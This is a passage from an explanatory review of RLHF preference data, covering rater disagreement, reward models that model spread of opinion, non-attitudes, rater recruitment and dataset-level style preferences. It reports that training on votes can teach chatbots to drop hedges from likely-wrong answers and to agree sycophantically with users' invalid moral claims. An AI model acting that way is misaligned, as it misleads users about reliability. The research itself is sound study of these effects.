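When raters can check an answer, dropping the hedge raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right, so the chatbot would do best to hedge whenever it was less sure than that. Raters who can't check prefer the plain version by 0.4 points whether it is right or wrong, so with them the chatbot would do best never to hedge, even when it is almost certainly mistaken.

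People can learn how much to trust a hedged answer if they find out whether it was right. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues told participants after every question whether Marvin had been right, and Marvin used weakeners only with wrong answers. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on strengtheners 99% of the time and on weakeners about 1%. A rater who votes on one pair of answers and moves on to the next doesn't get this feedback.

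### When raters are right to object

A rater who can't check the facts can reasonably vote against hedged answers, which were wrong 64.0% of the time in the test by Sadi and colleagues, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But training on such votes teaches the chatbot to drop its hedges, even from answers that are likely to be wrong, so a missing hedge no longer indicates that an answer is more reliable.

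Raters may also object to hedges that express uncertainty by saying "not sure". Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, report 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, participants were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

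Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that people thought less of an advisor who said "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win", but not of one who gave the Cubs a 57 percent chance of winning. The exception was "probably", which people disliked when it came from an otherwise confident advisor.

The hedge that Fein and colleagues used is very close to the wording that hurt the advisors, so more informative hedges might hurt a chatbot less. But much of the advisors' advice was about sports results, which nobody can know in advance. Raters may be less forgiving of a chatbot that gives Dodoma a 60% chance of being Tanzania's capital, because that answer admits ignorance of a settled fact.

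A clearly worded hedge helps only if it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged whether an AI partner had picked the intended puzzle piece. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages described the piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had placed these hedges knowing which moves were wrong. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty instead, people deferred to them without making better decisions. A rater who penalises hedges of that quality discards little useful information.

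People do not always prefer the advice that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants ranked several styles of AI advice for evaluating information. Their favourite style produced no reliable gain in accuracy, and the style with the largest gain ranked in the middle.

Some raters may want the chatbot not to take a side on contested topics. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people generally preferred answers with a less human-like tone. One of its datasets contains many questions about values, and the paper suggests that on such topics people prefer an impersonal tone to a model that asserts a specific opinion. This evidence is indirect because the paper measured tone, not the number of viewpoints. In PRISM, warnings and caveats had almost no effect on ratings. Raters in some datasets favor definitive answers, while raters in others disfavor them.

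## How often raters disagree, and why

Raters also disagree within the same dataset, even about the same two answers. In MultiPref, votes diverged in 39% of pairs, including the necklace answers that split four raters. Raters may split because somebody made a mistake, because they want different things, or because some had no real preference and chose an answer only because the form required one. To learn about taste from the votes, we need to know how common each of these causes is.

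### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can make raters look more like-minded than they are. Two people who usually pick the longer answer will often agree even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

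A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs, each with a long and a short answer. One picks the long answer 70 times and the other picks it 60 times. Both pick the long answer in 50 pairs and the short one in 20, so their raw agreement is 70%. If they had voted independently at the same rates, they would be expected to both pick the long answer in 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6) and the short one in 12% (0.3 × 0.4), for an expected agreement of 54%. Their kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

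Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low simply when raters give nearly every item the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use remembered preferences, one person checking the materials accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

Raters can also disagree about whether two answers are tied. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes two groups of raters who judged 209 pairs and gave the same verdict on 70% of them. They chose opposite answers on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other declared a tie. Weighted kappa allows for this by counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, which Zhang and colleagues use, a disagreement between opposite ends of a five-step scale counts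 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

### Split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously released only in combined form. They say a pair of answers has diverging preferences if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a clear preference. They also counted the pairs in which raters on both sides had a clear preference.

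| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Clear preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more points as a clear preference.

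The share of split pairs also depends on how many people vote. If every rater has an 80% chance of choosing answer A, two raters will split on 32% of pairs and four raters on 59%. With one vote per pair, as in arena data, no pair can split, so the same differences of opinion go unrecorded.

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset.

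| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake was present or mattered | 14% | 24% |
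| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model could not do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing was better | 20% | 0% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt was about the differences between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot. One answer used a numbered list of points such as spiciness and broth, and the other gave each city its own heading. Raters could disagree about both the layout and the amount of detail.

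The samples are small. Even if the percentages are based on 100 pairs, sampling error alone means verbosity could contribute to 29% to 48% of MultiPref's diverging pairs. The coders also had to judge the causes, and their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement, even though raters usually favour longer answers, because a minority still prefer shorter ones.

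The list has no category for how firmly an answer is stated. Disagreements about hedging could have been counted under verbosity, unclear tasks or complexity, so these figures don't show how often they occur.

### What reward models do with a split vote

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to train reward models on each dataset, then tested them on 500 held-back pairs. One of the HelpSteer2 models predicted raters' scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they clearly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

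Developers often train on the majority's choice, which discards the minority's votes. Training on every vote instead made Bradley-Terry models less confident in general, but no better at identifying which pairs divided people. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the model trained on majority choices gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on every vote. On pairs that raters agreed were ties, the figure also fell, from 66% to 58%. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together, which is also how it represents a tie.

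AI judges also tend to pick a winner even when human raters disagree. With a standard judging prompt, they picked one in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. When a request was ambiguous, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. People can reasonably prefer either approach, but a developer who relies on such a judge will favour the longer answers.

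### Predicting a spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict how much opinions vary as well as how good an answer is. Their main version treats the scores that different raters would give an answer as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A rater's verdict depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of less than 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a clear one. Training makes the predicted share of each verdict match the raters' actual votes.

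Suppose the average gap is zero. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of raters will declare a tie and almost nobody will have a clear preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will declare a tie, and 45% will have a clear preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model gives the answers equal scores in both cases.

To find divisive pairs, the researchers calculated

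|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

where λ is a weight that they tuned on separate data. A low value means that the averages are close together compared with the spread of opinion, which suggests that raters will split. For HelpSteer2 they also tried a model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It treats an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The measure of success was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the method rates a random pair on which raters had clear but opposing preferences as more divisive than a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

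| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choice | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model for each dataset raised AUROC by about 0.16 over the best Bradley-Terry model. Part of that gain comes from the older models doing slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low, and a developer who used this method to remove divisive pairs would also remove many pairs that raters agreed on. But predicting the spread did not make the main version worse at picking the answer raters preferred.

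Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a mathematical problem with learning the spread from votes. If scores follow bell curves and a dataset records only which answer won, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so no number of votes can determine how large the spread is. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming a fixed amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for ties and clear preferences also fix the scale, but many datasets contain only wins and losses.

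Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each answer, one for whether it passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its average score must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the chance of passing the low threshold is 69% instead, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

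The extra labels helped on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2. After training on MultiPref, a small Bradley-Terry model chose the better answer 71.7% of the time. Adding a spread without the labels raised this to 73.2%, and versions with the labels reached 78.4% to 82.1%. On a second test, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, and at least two of the three versions with labels did slightly worse. However, versions trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, beat it on both tests.

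However, the researchers took the labels from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from human raters. The improvement may therefore come from how those models score quality rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

### Mistakes and lasting tastes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' errors. Their coding partly supports this, since errors played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. But the coding shows only that the answers differed in ways people could reasonably disagree about, not that a rater who chose the shorter answer would choose it again.

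The distinction matters because random mistakes do less damage than one might expect. They mostly narrow the gap between a reward model's scores without reversing their order. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. With 30% of the pairs swapped, the smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly. Its average score gap halved when about 16% of pairs were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

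Two of Wu's results are less reassuring. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores removed nearly all of what the models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps removed little. Raters are presumably most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. When Wu swapped half of all pairs, so that the votes contained no information about quality, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model that can learn little from the votes may rely on length instead.

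Researchers need several votes from the same person to tell whether a preference lasts. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed in how much they rewarded length, and found smaller but stable differences for refusals and for lists and headings. But for most features, the weight a person gave the feature varied at least as much between conversations as it did between people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. Simulations showed that with so few conversations, the correlation would be this low even if the stable differences were real.

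Arena votes also show signs of individual taste. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model to 115,396 votes. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users differed widely in how much they valued it, and they also differed in their tastes for length and tables. The researchers then simulated a service that gets answers from ten chatbots and shows the user one. When the service chose using only the prompt, users preferred its choice to the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single chatbot in the sample, 54% of the time. When it also took the user's tastes into account, the figure was 65%.

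Chen and colleagues got only tiny gains from personal information, perhaps because they had to learn each user's tastes from about six conversations and then predict real choices. Fradkin and colleagues' figures, by contrast, are predictions from their own statistical model for a service that already knows each user's tastes. In another of their simulations, a service that learned from 40 votes per user got 58% of the benefit of knowing the user's tastes. Tastes may therefore matter a good deal and still take dozens of votes to learn.

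### Asking the same person twice

A rater with a settled preference should make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one answer in each pair drawing on personal details about them. Ten returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%).

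These figures are rough. With only 29 comparisons, the true rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from about 41% to 75%, and the uncertainty is even greater because only ten people made the choices. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so a changed answer was not necessarily a reversal. Someone comparing two answers to a stranger's question may well be less consistent, since these participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

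*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from a different field, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. It repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions, changing the order and position of the details so that people would not recognise the repeats. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, on average 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their usual choice. People were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

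The two studies report different measures, which can be related with simple arithmetic. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is also the overall rate in the chatbot retest. Two people who share a favourite and each pick it 80% of the time will also agree 68% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed about three-quarters of the time, so in principle much of the disagreement between raters could come from each person's own inconsistency.

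### Votes that may not express a preference

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some votes reflect no preference at all, and that researchers should find out which votes reflect a preference before deciding how to combine them. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

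Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, constructed preferences, and measurement failures, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. Genuine preferences should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. These preferences contain some information but can change with the wording or situation.

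Researchers looked for repeated ratings in PRISM and found 44 cases in which a participant rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. That participant may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, so a taste for nuance can itself be a constructed preference.

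These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers had already selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended partly on content. A greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so inconsistent ratings of greetings count as non-attitudes almost by definition. PRISM participants also rated up to four answers side by side, so the same plain greeting might have received 100 next to a broken reply and 10 next to a charming one.

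Wu's experiment on choice blindness tested whether raters notice when someone changes their vote. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. In four trials per person, the page where they explained their choice showed the answer they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

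This is evidence that many choices were weakly held, but not that they were arbitrary. People may have forgotten which text they chose, or noticed the swap and not wanted to correct the form. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

Raters may also lack a preference because both answers are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers instead of choosing a winner. Three people judged each prompt, and for 79% of the 107 prompts a majority accepted at least two answers. The researchers argue that choosing a single winner hides this agreement. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the same would have been true of about 80% of prompts. Participants who accepted two answers may also have preferred one of them.

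The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that reward models don't need perfectly consistent raters. The Bradley-Terry model treats each vote as probabilistic. If someone would choose answer A 75% of the time, a reward model can learn that weak preference from enough votes. Votes that reflect no preference should cancel out. Pooled votes can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its votes into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97.

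Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, and they agree that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But they object that arbitrary votes don't always cancel out. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters gave ratings that were on average 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

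The same could happen with length. Suppose 30% of raters have a real preference, split evenly between a long answer and a short one. The other 70% have no preference, but 60% of their votes go to the long answer because it looks more thorough. The long answer then wins 57% of all votes, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.28 higher. More votes would make that figure more precise, and it would appear perfectly reliable in a split-half test.

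Having raters judge a small share of pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would help reveal this. In the example, raters with a real preference would nearly always repeat their choice, while the others would repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

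## Whose votes define the reward

Votes reflect only the preferences of the people who cast them, so a developer who recruits different raters may end up with a different reward model and a chatbot with different habits. The main datasets come from different groups, including contractors who passed a test, crowdworkers, volunteers on a website and Reddit users, and their votes often conflict. But these groups judged different texts under different instructions, so the conflicts don't necessarily mean that their tastes differ.

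### How developers find raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired InstructGPT's contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers to the same prompt and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its researchers and looked for at least 75% agreement, though it did not apply the cutoff strictly. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

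The test favoured people who already ranked answers much as the researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%.

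These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same suppliers who did not take the test and produced no training data. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made raters' tastes more alike, though the comparison is rough because the two groups may have judged different answers. The untested raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did, but InstructGPT was so much better that differences in taste would hardly have mattered.

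Anthropic selected its early raters by how well they wrote. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Anthropic invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. It reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. The company assumed that people who wrote interesting messages would also judge replies well.

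Anthropic mostly let these raters decide what "helpful" meant. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

Meta recruited more widely for Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters completed training and attention checks, and human reviewers audited their written explanations.

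Zhang, Milli and colleagues count 115 raters and 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF. If the 20 busiest workers supplied 80% of the dataset, they made nearly 7,000 comparisons each on average. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. A prolific rater who disliked long answers could therefore noticeably affect a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, but not a model trained on either of the other datasets.

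*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) criticises LMArena for relying on anonymous, self-selected voters. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in saying so. The criticism is still fair, because a developer can't check whether anonymous voters resemble a chatbot's users. Reddit's voters are also self-selected. They upvote other people's comments, and researchers turn those votes into preference pairs by treating the more popular of two comments as the winner.

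A company can also ask its own users to compare answers. Users know what they wanted, but some will click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, tracking how often each person prefers the stronger one, and training only on the votes of people who seem attentive. This could also exclude people with different tastes, because someone who reads closely but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive.

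Raters with more expertise cost more to hire. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on the rater's education and country, whereas Petrova and colleagues paid a general sample £9 an hour. Developers also hire specialists, such as MultiPref's experts. The leading companies publish little about who their experts are or which firms supply them, which is part of the opacity Lambert describes.

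Which group a developer should recruit depends on what the votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three views:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' standards to more answers than the designers could judge themselves. Testing raters against the designers' own labels makes sense on this view, and OpenAI's screening test fits it.
- **Evidence.** Votes are evidence about something else, such as which answer is correct. The developer should choose people who are likely to know.
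- **Authority.** Raters have a right to decide how the chatbot behaves because they represent the public. The developer should choose them through a random, representative process.

The case for a representative sample of raters seems strongest for style, because experts have no special knowledge of how long an answer should be. A common quality check is to drop raters who often disagree with the rest. This makes sense if there is a right answer, but it would also remove people who simply prefer short answers.

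### What the votes in a dataset can reveal

If every answer in a dataset were a bulleted list, the votes could not show whether raters like lists, because votes can only reveal preferences about ways in which the paired answers differ. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls these differences the dataset's measurable preferences. The dataset's expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer raters chose.

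Their method first converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to summarise the result using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to capture one recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

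In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a given feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. Another model then uses that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't correlate with its values. The process uses no votes up to this point, so a developer could check whether the answers differ in useful ways before paying anyone to compare them.

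The last step brings in the votes. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z says how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β shows how the feature is related to the vote when length is held constant. The researchers report the result as a change in win rate. If A wins 59.5% of the time when it has more formatting than B, and 40.5% when it has less, formatting has an effect of +19 points.

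The features predict annotators' choices, but less well than an ordinary reward model. Their improvement over guessing averaged about two-thirds of the reward model's, though the figure was 93% for LMArena and only 30% for HH-RLHF. When Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers and prompts that were not in English, so the results concern matters of taste among people writing in English.

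| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Says it depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) | 12% |
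| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |

Movva and colleagues find that raters across the datasets generally prefer direct answers and structured formatting. Raters differ more over how definitive a response should be. A definitive answer gains 8 points on Reddit, while a definitive opinion loses 8 in PRISM.

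However, one person could easily hold all of these preferences. The researchers learned the features separately for each dataset, so similar descriptions can refer to different things. In PRISM's conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion, giving a definitive opinion means taking a side. Participants disliked that, but they disliked it even more when the chatbot declined to say anything. Many Reddit comments answer requests for advice, where a definitive answer saves the reader effort. In HH-RLHF, the feature for uncertainty includes answers that express confusion or reluctance and give no information. A rater can dislike those answers and still like one that says "probably" where appropriate.

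A reward model may not learn that distinction. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to use Google. The other was a fluent explanation with errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors, when there are 538. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the training data. But in its other two confident mistakes on the same test, the model also scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

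To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues had an AI judge apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Many conflicts remained, so different definitions can't explain all of them. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which had the largest negative effect of any of these features in PRISM. Reddit users liked answers that emphasised harms and drawbacks, while Community Alignment's raters did not. Developers who mix these datasets may therefore be training on contradictory votes.

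### Agreeing with the user

The datasets also differ in how strongly raters favour answers that agree with them. This matters for style because a chatbot that agrees too readily will leave out qualifications the user needs. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, part of Meta's research on sycophancy, which they define as agreement in cases that call for correction, qualification or resistance.

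The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader placed every answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The lean towards agreement is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

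| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Lean (points) | Lean on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the lean towards agreement is harmless, because many of the users' claims were right. On valid factual claims, the lean was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The invalid moral claims, which include mistaken views about how to treat other people, are more worrying. Arena voters leaned towards agreement with these claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the lean rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in the Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

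Community Alignment leans less toward agreeable answers than HH-RLHF and the Arena, even after leaving out ties, where both answers were equally agreeable. Ties made up almost 70% of its comparisons. The more agreeable answer won 52% of the remaining comparisons in Community Alignment and 59% in both HH-RLHF and the Arena. The difference between HH-RLHF and the Arena therefore comes from their different shares of ties.

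The AI grader matched human judgments on about 92% of the items used to check it, and two other graders also found the smallest lean in Community Alignment. Meta built that dataset, so its researchers were partly comparing their own work with other people's. They don't conclude that Community Alignment's raters are less susceptible to flattery, and they point out that the three groups had different tasks. Arena voters are real users choosing their favourite answer, while HH-RLHF paid crowdworkers to act as users. People may be more pleased to hear that they are right when the moral question comes from their own life.

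### Different people or different tasks

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The raters | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | Chose the more helpful answer, or the more harmful one |
| PRISM | The raters | 21 different models | Scored up to four answers |
| Community Alignment | The raters and the researchers | One model, asked for diverse answers | Chose the best of four |
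| LMArena | The voters | Usually two different models | Chose the better answer |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Reddit users | Upvoted comments |

Any of these differences could produce conflicting votes even if the same people had rated everything. Refusals are the clearest case. Refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points in LMArena, while helping with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 in HH-RLHF. But roughly a quarter of HH-RLHF comes from a task in which raters tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two, which counts as the worse answer in the dataset. Those raters were following instructions to identify the more harmful answer and may not have objected to it.

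The answers shown to raters matter too. Community Alignment's raters were told to start conversations about values, as PRISM's were. Yet Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed mainly in content. For Community Alignment, Meta had asked a single model for several answers representing "diverse values", which varied what the answers recommended but left their style fairly uniform.

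This way of generating answers also produced a misleading result. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Raters probably rejected such answers for not addressing the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

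An experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues shows how much the answers matter when the rater stays the same. They made three versions of PRISM with the same prompts but with answers from the original 21 models, from one Llama model sampled repeatedly, or from the same Llama model asked for a diverse set. GPT-4o was the rater for all three and always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as respect for tradition.

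Llama models fine-tuned on the first two versions barely changed. Their answers were closer to the chosen value than the original models' answers only about half the time. Fine-tuning on the diverse answers raised that figure to between 70% and 90%. The rater and its preference were the same every time, although the first two sets of trained models made it look as if the rater had no strong preference. The experiment concerned values, but the same should be true of style, so raters who like hedges can't teach a chatbot to hedge if none of the answers they see contains one.

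Votes can also reflect which chatbots happened to be available. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of PRISM and compared their accuracy on pairs they had and had not seen. The strongest predictor of accuracy was which chatbot had written the answers. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the writing of popular chatbots and score it higher. If the best chatbots of late 2023 often used lists, a reward model could learn to reward lists even if the raters cared only about the content.

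### Studies that change only the raters

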